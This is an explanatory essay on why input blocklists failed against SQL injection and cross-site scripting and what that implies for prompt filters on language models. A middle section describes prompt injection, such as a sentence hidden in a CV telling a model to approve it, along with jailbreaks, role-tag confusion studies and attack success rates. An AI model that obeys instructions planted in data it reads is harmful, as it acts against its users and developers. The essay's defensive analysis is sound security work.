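# Why Input Blocklists Failed in Software Security, and What That Says About Prompt Filters

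## Filtering input: the basic ideas

An input blocklist is a rule that searches incoming text for known dangerous patterns, rejects or removes whatever matches, and lets the rest through. Programmers have used such rules since the 1990s to stop injection attacks, in which a system runs text that an outsider supplied as data as if it were an instruction. The best-known target is the database behind a website. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a search box, and the database executes it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have a related weakness, and many companies that deploy them now filter incoming text too.

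### Instructions and data in one channel

Programs get much of their work done by writing commands for other programs. When a shop's website looks up a customer, it writes a query in SQL, the language most databases accept, by joining its own fixed text to whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

Everything here except Smith came from the programmer. The database engine, though, receives a single string of characters with nothing attached to show who wrote which part, and has only the punctuation to go on. The quotation marks tell it where the data starts and stops. Now a customer called O'Brien comes along:

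`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The engine reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, treats the letter O as the whole surname, and tries to parse the rest as SQL. That fails, and O'Brien gets an error message. An attacker could put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the engine would run it with all the website's permissions.

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, trace every kind of injection to "a weak boundary between control and data channels". The flaw is the same whether the interpreter (whatever acts on the text) is a database engine, a browser or a command shell. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place attacks on language models in the same family. They also include an example older than any of these,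 in which telephone networks carried their control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could forge the tones.

### What each defence does to O'Brien

GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) defines input validation as a technique that lets only properly formatted data into a component. Validation can use a blocklist, which rejects input that matches listed, known bad forms, or an allowlist, which accepts only input that matches listed, known good forms. Older texts call these blacklists and whitelists. Sanitization alters the input to make it harmless instead of rejecting it. Escaping, the mildest form of sanitization, encodes special characters so that one particular interpreter treats them as plain text.

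| Treatment | What the rule does | What happens to O'Brien |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Rejects any input with an apostrophe | The site turns the customer away |
| Strict allowlist | Accepts letters only | The site turns the customer away |
| Looser allowlist | Accepts letters, hyphens and apostrophes | The name passes, and the query still breaks |
| Sanitization by removal | Deletes apostrophes | The database stores OBrien, which is wrong |
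| Escaping for SQL | Doubles the apostrophe | The database stores O'Brien correctly |

Removing characters does no harm when they carry no meaning. Okta's guidance for developers gives the example of a US phone number, which people write with brackets, dots or hyphens. Keeping only the digits makes every version the same. Removing characters from a surname, however, can change the name. The looser allowlist is the more instructive failure because its validation is correct. It accepts O'Brien, a real name in a proper format, but the name still breaks the query.

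In the mock sermon *Doing Right by Neighbor O'Hara*, Bogk argues that no character is dirty in itself. Its effect depends on the interpreter that receives it, and the programmer often can't know at input which interpreter that will be. Doubling the apostrophe in O'Brien is right for SQL, but a web page would show readers O''Brien. A year later, another developer might pass the same stored name to a directory service or put it in a script, and the original cleaning would protect neither. Bogk would still validate input for what it is supposed to be, but would encode it at output, when the next interpreter is known. Databases also offer parameterized queries, which avoid encoding altogether by fixing the command's structure before the values arrive.

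### When the filter and the interpreter disagree

If a programmer filters input anyway, the filter has to determine what a piece of text would do inside the interpreter. To do that, it must parse the text the same way the interpreter does. A parser mismatch is any input that the two parse differently.

Sassaman and colleagues formalize this with a sender that encodes a message M as E(M) and a receiver that decodes it with D. Communication is correct when D(E(M)) = M. An attacker looks for a case where the equation fails and the receiver does something useful to the attacker as a result. Applied to a filter, the same idea requires the filter and the interpreter to parse every input the filter lets through in the same way.

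Their approach, known as language-theoretic security or LangSec, treats the set of acceptable inputs as a language with a grammar. Linguists and computer scientists rank grammars by how powerful a machine it takes to recognize them, and a weaker machine cannot reliably check a language that needs a stronger one. Blocklists are usually written with regular expressions, which in their classical form can describe only the lowest-ranked languages. They cannot check that every bracket closes when brackets can nest to any depth, as they can in SQL. One group of researchers had still modelled legitimate queries at this lowest level, arguing that recursion that needs a stronger machine did not occur in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four instances of it in the grammar of the PostgreSQL database.

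Even a strong enough filter can fail if its grammar differs from the target database's. Several research tools checked queries against a proper grammar, but took it from a general SQL standard or another parser, and their designers never proved that it matched the target database. PostgreSQL had a flaw of this kind in 2006. A validator that assumed one byte per character would accept a string that the database, using a multi-byte encoding, read as ending early. A tool called Dejector avoided the problem by using PostgreSQL's own parser, but this tied it to one revision of that parser.

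The same problem occurs outside databases. Some certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, read the whole of a requested site name, while certain browsers stopped at a special character in the middle. An attacker could therefore get a certificate for an obscure site that a browser accepted as PayPal's. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes the Android "Master Key" bugs, where the components that verified an app's signature and installed the app unpacked the same file differently. An attacker could therefore install something other than what the phone had verified. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

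A procedure exists for proving that a filter and its interpreter agree when the grammar is deterministic context-free, a simpler class that covers the main open-source databases. For more complex grammars, no general procedure can exist. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that adding a detector to a vulnerable program replaces one unsolvable problem with another. They grant that the detector may help against well-known attacks, but it leaves the original weakness in place and can add exploitable bugs of its own.

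The demand for an exact match, taken literally, is stricter than it needs to be. A filter that accepts only digits doesn't need to parse SQL, since every parser involved treats digits alike. Sassaman and colleagues note that the placeholders that cause "format string" bugs in the C language follow such a simple pattern that a short routine can accept every input without them and reject the rest. Problems arise when a filter accepts open-ended text and tries to pick out the bad parts. Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that avoiding the design errors on their list would have prevented 35. They were evaluating a theory they advocate, so the figure is probably generous, but even half of it would be a lot for a library whose main purpose is cryptography.

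### Enumerating badness

The most quoted attack on blocklists comes from Ranum, the inventor of the proxy firewall. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) ranks "enumerating badness" second, meaning the habit of listing every known bad thing and blocking it. In Ranum's account, the habit made sense when there were about fifteen well-known ways to break into a network, because an administrator could think about each one. By around 1992, bad things had begun to outnumber good ones. In 2005 a typical antivirus package recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and by industry estimates another 200 to 700 threats appeared each month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Listing those 30 and allowing only them to run would take less work, and would also stop viruses nobody had yet seen.

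Ranum had made this mistake himself. One of his firewall products, from 1994, included a log analyser that looked for known bad events. He rewrote it to discard entries he knew were uninteresting and report the rest, and it found problems he would never have thought to search for. On a banking project, the client wanted to divert known attacks from the website. Ranum persuaded them to divert every request that did not match a complete list of well-formed addresses. He reports that the site held up well but gives no figures.

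Executives used to tell Ranum that their networks were too complicated for a list of everything legitimate. He replied that a technology chief who doesn't know what the technology is doing should not hold the job. His argument works well for installed software but is weaker for text. A company can easily list thirty programs, but it can't write a short list of every acceptable surname, product review or email. An allowlist loose enough to accept all of them will also let through a lot of text that an interpreter might act on.

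Blocklists have also stayed popular for less principled reasons. An engineer can put one in front of a program without rewriting or even understanding the program, and the day after an attack can add a line and show that the attack no longer works. Subscribing to someone else's list is even cheaper (Ranum quotes $29.95 a year). An overly strict allowlist also draws quick complaints from the real customers it turns away, while a gap in a blocklist goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

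Few critics of blocklists want to abolish them. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post endorsing Ranum's essay, accepts blocklists "in helper roles for spot fixes" but calls them fatally flawed as a primary defence. Radical Notion's *CWE-94*, a copy of an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, warns against relying only on a search for malicious input, because the search will probably miss something, especially when the surrounding code changes.

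### Prompts, injections and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Before the model answers, the application builds a single sequence of tokens, called the prompt, from the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps a web page or an email that the model fetched. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The developer meant the CV as data, but inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no distinction between data and instructions.

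Developers mark the parts of a model's input with role tags, which label text as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool, and models are trained to give each source its proper authority. These tags are much weaker than quotation marks in SQL, which the engine enforces every time. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity while it processed identical text under different tags, so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the tag. Then they gave the models text that was written like a user's but tagged as tool output. In three of the models, the probes rated it on average 79% to 88% likely to be user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes rated the text least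 likely to be from a user to 70% when they rated it most likely.

Narisetty and colleagues say the SQL remedy does not carry over to prompts because SQL has a grammar that separates code from values and ordinary language does not. David C thinks a blocklist works no better for prompts, because an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways.

The CV trick is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model follows against the wishes of its user or developer. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets the model to produce something it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, has objected to people using the term for jailbreaks (Willison 2024). By the test quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, there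 is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Usage remains unsettled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, file jailbreaks under prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count jailbreaks as injections when the user's text impersonates a more trusted role.

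This difference affects how a filter can work. A request for help with a nerve agent is suspicious whoever sends it, so a filter against jailbreaks can look for the subject. But "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page. The same words can be harmless or malicious, just as an apostrophe can be part of O'Brien's name or part of an SQL injection.

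### Scores and thresholds

Most prompt filters today are classifiers, which are models trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. They may screen the main model's input, its output, or both. A classifier can recognize a paraphrase that isn't on any list of phrases. It returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. Blocking harmless text is a false positive, and letting harmful text through is a false negative. For a given classifier, raising the threshold reduces false positives but risks more false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

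Because attacks are rare, even a filter with low error rates can block far more harmless prompts than hostile ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter misses 5% of the hostile prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 95 attacks but also blocks about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked prompts is an attack. If the operator raises the threshold for blocking until the filter blocks only 0.1% of harmless prompts, it still blocks about 1,000 of them a day, and it may now miss 20 attacks instead of five.

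Published scores often don't reflect the choice of threshold. A common measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Narisetty and colleagues cite a perfect AUC of 1.00 on standard tests for a detector called Attention Tracker. On another set of attacks, the detector missed 69%.

Attackers can also try again. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" for security, since a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Narisetty and colleagues quote test results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, in which injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one success about 99% of the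 time, so some targets evidently resisted much better than others. Even so, the success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to what a patient attacker will achieve.

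## SQL injection: from escaping quotes to parameterized queries

On Christmas Day 1998, the hacker magazine *Phrack* published the first public description of SQL injection. The article, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), explained that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one message. If a web page pasted a visitor's text into a query, the visitor could add a second command, and the server would run both. One of rain.forest.puppy's colleagues had reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

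The article also advised programmers to put quotation marks around every string that came from a visitor and double any apostrophe inside it, which rain.forest.puppy thought "protects everything". They should check that numbers contained only digits, and block the server's extended procedures, which reach outside the database. "Best of all", they should stop writing raw SQL in web pages and pass the visitor's text as parameters to procedures stored on the server. The US government was still urging software companies to do something close to this last suggestion in 2024. In the years between, many programmers tried to make the text itself safe.

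### A login form, before and after

The usual teaching example is a login form. In the version by Shiflett (2004), in *SQL Injection*, the site counts the accounts that match the username and password, and lets the visitor in if it finds one:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM users
WHERE username = 'chris' AND password = '...'
```

Now suppose the visitor doesn't know the password and types `chris' /*` as the username. The site pastes it in:

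```
SELECT count(*) FROM users
WHERE username = 'chris' /*' AND password = '...'
```

The apostrophe closes the string early. The two characters at the end open a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. The query now only looks for an account called chris. This attack needs no second command, so it doesn't depend on the batch feature that rain.forest.puppy had found in SQL Server. The attacker can also try as often as he likes and, as Shiflett points out, can often guess the column names from the labels in the form.

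### Blocking words

Many programmers' first idea was to look for SQL in the input. In November 2005 a reader called Vincent posted a filter that did this under Shiflett's article, and said it had worked so far. It searched the end of each web address for a list of strings that included SELECT, UNION, UPDATE, INSERT and AND, and stopped the page if it found one. One reader called it a "very nice solution". Another pointed out, a month after Vincent's post, that it ignored cookies and submitted forms, which can carry an attack just as well.

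Vincent's list ignores capitals and word boundaries, so AND also blocks Sandra and Anderson. The list as he posted it also misses the username that defeats Shiflett's login form, which consists of a name, an apostrophe and a comment mark. Vincent could have added the apostrophe, but then the site would have rejected O'Brien again.

### Magic quotes

PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, tried to solve the problem for everyone at once with a feature called magic quotes. PHP's *What are Magic Quotes* describes how the language automatically put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character in incoming form data, web addresses and cookies. MySQL treats a character after a backslash as plain text, so O'Brien arrived as `O\'Brien` and went into the database correctly. The feature was on by default, so it gave some protection even to programmers who had never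 heard of SQL injection. The PHP manual later credited it with helping "a few beginners" write safer code without knowing it.

This was the mistake Bogk warns against, since PHP escaped text on arrival, before anyone knew where it would be used. The PHP manual mentions one symptom, emails full of stray backslashes. A careful programmer who escaped a name again just before the query would store the extra backslashes with it. thePHP.cc, a PHP consultancy, explains that a program could not switch magic quotes off while running, so it had to detect whether they were on and then undo the escaping.

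The setting also varied between servers. PHP's configuration file for development turned magic quotes on, while its file for live sites turned them off, mainly for speed. Code that resisted an attack in development could therefore go live with no protection.

One of Shiflett's readers called magic quotes the best option for most people, since the feature offered an automatic "guarantee". Shiflett replied that it was among the worst features PHP had. The language's developers eventually took the same view. PHP's *Request for Comments* on removing the feature states that everyone involved agreed magic quotes were "not the best solution to any problem", but that people used them anyway or left them on. PHP deprecated the feature in version 5.3 and removed it in 5.4, released in 2012.

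### Data that comes back later

Magic quotes had a further gap because they escaped only incoming data. When a query contains `O\'Brien`, the database treats the backslash as an escape character and correctly stores O'Brien with a bare apostrophe. If another part of the site later reads the name back and pastes it into a second query, magic quotes don't escape it again, and the apostrophe breaks that query. PHP had a separate setting that escaped text from databases and files, but it was off by default.

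In second-order injection, an attacker stores text that will change a query when the site uses it later. Shiflett imagines someone who registers a username containing a condition that is true of every row in the table. Each time the site then looks up that user's records, it gets everybody's. A check at registration might not catch the attack, because the site handles the text correctly at that point and the damage happens months later in code that somebody else wrote.

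This failure comes from a habit of sorting data into clean and dirty by its source. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to SQL Injection prevention*, a long tutorial for PHP programmers, argues that only the data's destination matters. A string that goes into a query needs the treatment for strings, whether it came from a stranger, the site's own database or the programmer.

### Numbers have no quotes to escape

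Escaping can fail even when a program applies it to every value at the right time. rain.forest.puppy had already described such a case in 1998. One of Microsoft's template systems doubled apostrophes automatically, which made text fields fairly safe, but numbers appear in SQL without quotation marks. If a query ends in `phone = ` followed by whatever the visitor typed, the visitor can type a number and then more SQL. Because there is no string to break out of, the input needs no apostrophes, and an escaping function returns it unchanged. The remedy is to strip the punctuation and accept only digits.

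In August 2005 a reader who was new to PHP asked Shiflett whether he could avoid all this by running the escaping function once over the finished query. It would have saved a lot of work, but by then the programmer's quotation marks and the attacker's look the same, and the function would escape both. Escaping on arrival is too early and escaping the whole query is too late. It has to happen as each value goes into its place, and the right treatment depends on the place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives four sets of rules for MySQL alone:

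| Part of the query | Example | What makes it safe when a programmer joins it by hand | Can a placeholder hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | A surname | Quotation marks around it, escaping inside it, and the right character encoding | Yes |
| Number | A customer number | A check that it has only digits, a sign and a decimal point | Yes |
| Table or column name | `price` | Backticks around it, and escaping of any backtick inside it | No |
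| Keyword | `DESC` | A choice from a fixed list, since no escaping exists | No |

A programmer who follows these rules perfectly writes a safe query. According to the tutorial, the problem is that people have to follow them by hand, every time, and often far from the line of code that runs the query. One developer assumes that another has already cleaned a value, or both clean it.

### Escaping functions that misread the text

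Character encoding, mentioned in the table's first row, exposes escaping to the parser mismatch described earlier. PHP's general-purpose function `addslashes()`, which does what magic quotes did, works one byte at a time. Some East Asian encodings use two bytes for a character, and the second can be the same byte as a backslash. The function may add a backslash that the database treats as the second half of a character, which leaves the apostrophe after it unprotected. One of Shiflett's readers had argued from the MySQL manual that `addslashes()` was as secure as MySQL's own escaping function. The *SQL Injection* page of the current PHP manual recommends avoiding such general functions because they work only in a narrow setting, such as MySQL with a single-byte character set.

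A database's own escaping functions are much safer than custom escaping code, because their programmers ought to know how the database reads text, but they can still fail. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (February 2025) lists four official escaping functions that failed to neutralize quotation marks in text with invalid encoding. The flaw had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and affected every supported version of the database.

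An attack required an unusual setup in which a program escaped text with one of these functions and then passed it to psql, the terminal where administrators type queries. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) explains that the functions and psql handled broken characters differently, so escaped text could still end a string early in psql. Because psql can also run operating system commands, an attacker could then run code on the machine.

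The security company Rapid7 found the PostgreSQL flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which press reports had linked to a breach of the US Treasury. In every scenario its researchers tested, running code through the BeyondTrust flaw they were studying also required the PostgreSQL one. BeyondTrust's December 2024 patch blocked the attack on its own product but did not fix the PostgreSQL flaw, which stayed open for about two more months. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-1094*, quotes a Rapid7 researcher who did not expect wide exploitation elsewhere, because the attack was so complicated. The case shows that a mismatch can survive for years in an official escaping function, even in a well-run project whose developers had already dealt with a similar problem in 2006, but it does not show that such functions fail often.

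### How a parameterized query works

A parameterized query, which programmers also call a prepared statement, removes the need to escape values. The programmer writes the login query with question marks, called placeholders, where the values will go:

`SELECT count(*) FROM users WHERE username = ? AND password = ?`

The program first sends the database only this text, which contains none of the visitor's input. The database parses it as an instruction to count the rows of one table that meet two conditions, each comparing a column with a value still to come. The structure of the query is now fixed. The program then sends the two values separately, and the database binds each to its placeholder, which means it fills the slot with the value without parsing it as SQL.

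If the visitor types `chris' /*` again, the database looks for an account whose username is exactly those nine characters, including the apostrophe, the space and the comment mark. It finds none, so the count is zero and the login fails. The comment mark can't hide the password check, because the database had finished looking for comments before the text arrived. O'Brien can log in normally, without anyone having to decide whether the apostrophe in his name is suspicious.

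The same separation prevents most of the earlier failures. A bound number can't become a command, and neither can a hostile username that the site reads back from storage and uses in a second query, provided that query is parameterized too. Encoding errors may still garble a name, but the database still treats the garbled name as a value.

Some prepared statements are imitations. PHP's database library PDO can fill in the placeholders itself, escaping each value and sending the database one ordinary string. This removes human error, which probably causes most injections, but it is still escaping, so it depends on the library and the database reading the same bytes in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* seems slightly too generous in treating it as equally safe because the library applies the right rule in the right place and the programmer can't forget it.

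### What a placeholder can't hold

Placeholders work only for values. A database can't determine the structure of a query before it knows which table to read or which column to sort by, so table names, column names and keywords have to be in the query text from the start. A shop that lets customers sort products by price or name, in ascending or descending order, must build that part of the query without placeholders.

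An allowlist is enough here because, unlike with surnames, the programmer knows every legitimate answer in advance, and there are only a few. The PHP manual's example uses `DESC` (descending order) if the visitor asked for exactly that, and `ASC` (ascending order) otherwise. Whatever the visitor sent, the query gets one of two words that the programmer wrote. The same method works for column names, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends it for another reason as well. A form that lets visitors name any column might let them set the one that marks an account as an administrator's, which even perfect escaping would not prevent.

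Programmers do overlook these places. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists a critical SQL injection from February 2026 in the sort order of FacturaScripts, an accounting program.

In May 2026, Drupal (2026), the project behind a widely used system for building websites, announced a highly critical SQL injection vulnerability in the code it had built to prevent SQL injection. Only sites that used PostgreSQL were vulnerable, but an attacker didn't need an account. According to the security company Corgea, Drupal's code bound the values but built the placeholders using labels that came with the visitor's data, so a visitor could influence the query's structure before the database finalized it. By 27 May, Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082* was reporting attempts to exploit the flaw.

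The PHP manual describes parameterized queries as the easiest and safest method but warns that they aren't enough on their own. It also advises programmers never to let a website connect to its database as the owner or an administrator. A successful injection can then do only what the website's account is allowed to do. The advice from rain.forest.puppy to block extended procedures had the same purpose.

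### MOVEit and the 2024 alert

In 2023 attackers used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer program. Companies tend to send their most sensitive files through such programs, so this single flaw exposed a great deal. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organizations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

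In March 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI responded with an alert to software makers, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*. The alert doesn't name the product, but Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) identifies it as MOVEit. The agencies say sanitization may stop some attacks, but call it "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often easy to bypass. They recommend parameterized queries instead, and note that MySQL introduced prepared statements in 2004, nearly twenty years before the MOVEit attacks. People in the field had been calling such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

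Much of the alert concerns management. CISA and the FBI want senior executives to order formal reviews of their companies' code. They also want companies to give programmers libraries that use the safe method by default, and to check each proposed change for unsafe queries before accepting it. This is sensible, because two decades of telling programmers to be careful had not solved the problem. Google goes further in its own code, using special data types so that a query built from a visitor's text won't compile.

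### Rare on websites, second in the rankings

Sources disagree on how common SQL injection still is. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says it peaked around 2010 and is "now rarely seen in websites". He attributes the decline to a decade of breaches, which led to better defaults. But MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ranks SQL injection second in its annual list, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before and behind only cross-site scripting, the equivalent flaw in web pages.

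The two claims conflict less than they seem to. MITRE's ranking draws on CVE records, the public entries that give each newly reported flaw a number, and those mostly cover software that many people install. Flaws in a shop's privately written website seldom get one. A flaw in a plug-in with a few hundred users also adds as much to the total as a flaw in a program that runs millions of sites. David C is talking about what one finds on websites, and he gives no figures, so it is hard to say what he means by "rarely".

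SQL injection's rise from third to second doesn't mean much either. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that SQL injection records increased by almost 1,000 in a year, but the number of CVE records rose overall, more of the organizations that publish them now label the type of flaw, and MITRE changed its method. Only four of the SQL injection flaws in the data were on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for operating system command injection, where the attacker's text reaches a command shell. This suggests that programmers still write many SQL injection flaws and that attackers use relatively few of them.

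Those few can matter a lot, as a flaw in WordPress showed in July 2026. *Unauthenticated SQL Injection in WordPress Core Fixed in 7.0.2* (Wolcott, 2026) describes how the flaw, in the central code of software that runs a large share of the world's websites, let an attacker with no account take over a site. One function expected a list of numbers. It cleaned input that arrived as a list, but joined plain text directly into the query without cleaning it. An earlier check would normally have rejected plain text, but a second bug caused WordPress to check a request against the rules for a different request. The function relied on validation elsewhere in the program, which is the arrangement *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns about. The repaired version converts any input to a list of whole numbers just before the query.

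A filter did help in this case. WordPress's co-founder wrote in *Important Security Update* (2026) that hosting companies and content networks had blocked the attack before the fix came out, and that this protected the vast majority of sites. He still told everyone to upgrade. The defenders had to block attacks on only one known flaw, and only until sites had updated, which is much easier than recognizing every possible injection. NIST's record shows that CISA had added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 21 July, four days after the fix.

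A remedy has been known since 1998, but programmers still paste values into SQL queries, partly because databases still accept such queries. The unsafe code is short, works in every ordinary test, and fails only when somebody types an apostrophe. A large program may contain thousands of queries, and an attacker needs only one that somebody wrote in a hurry or before prepared statements existed.

CISA puts more weight on the companies. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports the agency's finding that 41.5% of the entries on its list of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of flaw that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames this on organizational culture rather than technical difficulty. In *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), from the training organization SANS, an editor calls SQL injection the "least necessary"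 vulnerability and thinks that the pressure to ship fast will always win. Companies do have an incentive to ship fast, since they save the time and their customers suffer the breach.

Culture is a poor explanation for Drupal's flaw, though a good one for old code that nobody reviewed. Drupal's developers had done what CISA and the FBI recommend by giving programmers a shared layer that made the safe method the default. A mistake in that layer exposed every PostgreSQL site that depended on it. But the developers could fix it in one place, and nobody had to change the thousands of queries written on top of it.

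## Cross-site scripting: from stripping tags to safe templates

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the only type of flaw that MITRE ranks above SQL injection. Here the interpreter is the visitor's browser. A site puts text from one person into a page that another person opens, and the browser runs part of that text as JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. XSS is harder to prevent than SQL injection because a web page mixes several languages, each with its own special characters, and because many sites want to let members send some HTML, the markup behind bold text, links and pictures.

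Browsers normally prevent one site's scripts from reading what another site shows the same person. But an injected script arrives inside the trusted site's own page, so it gets that site's privileges. It can read private messages, send them elsewhere, or act as the logged-in user. *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (Grossman, 2007) points out that users can't protect themselves by updating their computers, because the fault is in the website.

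### Three routes into a page

In stored XSS, the attacker saves the text on the site, perhaps in a comment or profile, and the site sends it to everyone who opens that page. In reflected XSS, the text is in a link. *Defeating Script Injection Attacks with Browser-Enforced Embedded Policies* (Jim, Swamy and Hicks, 2007) gives the example of a "page not found" message that repeats the requested address. If the address contains a script and the site doesn't escape it, the script runs. The victim has to click the link, but the link shows the site's real domain name.

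The third form takes its name from the DOM, or document object model, the browser's internal tree of a page. In DOM XSS, the site's own JavaScript inserts untrusted text into the page unsafely, inside the browser. A welcome page might read a name from an address ending in `?name=Joe` and write a greeting with it, and an attacker can replace Joe with code. *Consideration Points Detecting Cross-Site Scripting* (2009), which credits Amit Klein with introducing this form, describes a variant that puts the attacker's text after a `#` in the address. Browsers don't send that part to the server, so a filter on the server can't inspect it. DOM XSS has grown as sites have moved more of their code into the browser. In The Daily Swig's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types*, the Google security engineer Krzysztof Kotowicz says that 50% to 60% of the XSS flaws in Google's applications are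 in browser-side code.

### The Samy worm

In 2005 MySpace was the most popular social network, with about 32 million members. It let them decorate their profiles with HTML, so it couldn't escape everything they typed and had to remove the dangerous parts instead. Samy, who wrote the worm, described the filter in *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm* after MySpace had fixed it. MySpace seemed to accept only a few tags, such as links, images and plain containers. It blocked script tags, links that ran JavaScript, and event handlers, which are attributes that run code when a visitor clicks or moves the mouse. According to a news report quoted in Granneman's *How to get 1 million MySpace friends*, it also deleted the word "javascript" from any text.

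The list of tags was close to an allowlist, but a permitted tag could still carry code. Some browsers of the time would run JavaScript from inside style information, the part of a page that sets colours and backgrounds. MySpace relied on its search for the forbidden word to prevent this. Samy split the word across two lines, so the filter found no match, and Internet Explorer joined the halves and ran the code. This is another parser mismatch, and it was hard to avoid. Jim and colleagues explain that browsers try to display every page, however malformed, and that each repairs mistakes in its own way. MySpace would have had to predict how every browser its members used would repair a page.

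Anyone who viewed Samy's profile while logged in sent him a friend request without knowing it. The script also added the line "but most of all, samy is my hero" to the viewer's profile and copied itself there, so it would run again for the next visitor. Samy released it just after midnight on 4 October, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*. He had 200 requests after eight hours and about 2,000 a few hours later. By 9:30 that evening he had more than a million, and within another hour MySpace had taken the site offline.

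Grossman compares this with two worms that spread between computers. In their first 24 hours, Code Red (2001) infected 359,000 machines and Blaster (2003) infected 336,000. The comparison is fair for speed but not for damage, because Samy's worm altered profiles on one site, which MySpace could shut down and clean, and its author mostly wanted to be famous. Still, many people had regarded XSS as a minor nuisance, and the programmer Ilia (2005) offered them the worm as "definitive proof that the threat is quite real".

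In June 2006, a worm called Yamanner infected almost 200,000 users of Yahoo's webmail. Yahoo's filter deleted an HTML attribute that attackers could use to extract information. The worm's message was harmless as sent, but deleting the attribute joined the text around it into a working script. Removing suspect text can therefore create an attack, as well as corrupt legitimate input such as the name O'Brien. Jim and colleagues conclude that a filter has to avoid introducing scripts as well as detect them.

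### The same value in different places

A site that needs only plain text can escape it. HTML escaping replaces each special character with a code, such as `&lt;` for the less-than sign, so the browser displays the sign instead of treating it as the start of a tag. This is enough for text in the body of a page.

HTML escaping isn't enough everywhere, as Kern (2014) explains in *Securing the Tangled Web*, drawing on experience on Google's security team. Suppose a member's profile has a field for a personal website, and someone enters an address that begins with `javascript:` instead of `https:`. The address does nothing when shown as text, but if the site makes it a link, the browser runs the rest of the address as code when a visitor clicks. Escaping doesn't help, because the address may contain no special HTML characters, so the site has to check how the address begins.

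O'Brien causes trouble here too. A programmer might put his name in an event handler, so that clicking a button greets him:

`onclick="greet('O&#39;Brien')"`

The programmer has escaped the apostrophe correctly for HTML. But the browser decodes the HTML before passing `greet('O'Brien')` to its JavaScript engine, where the apostrophe ends the string early. This breaks O'Brien's button, and an attacker could choose a name that runs malicious code.

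| Where the value goes | What the browser does with it | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the page | Decodes HTML and displays the result | HTML escaping |
| An ordinary attribute, such as an image's caption | Decodes HTML up to the closing quotation mark | Quotation marks around it and HTML escaping inside |
| A link's address | Decodes HTML, then follows the address | A check that it starts with a safe scheme such as `https:`, then HTML escaping |
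| JavaScript in an event handler | Decodes HTML, then runs the result | Escaping for JavaScript, then for HTML |

The order of escaping matters in the last row. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) describes a case where a programmer applied both kinds of escaping in the wrong order, so the JavaScript escaping had no effect.

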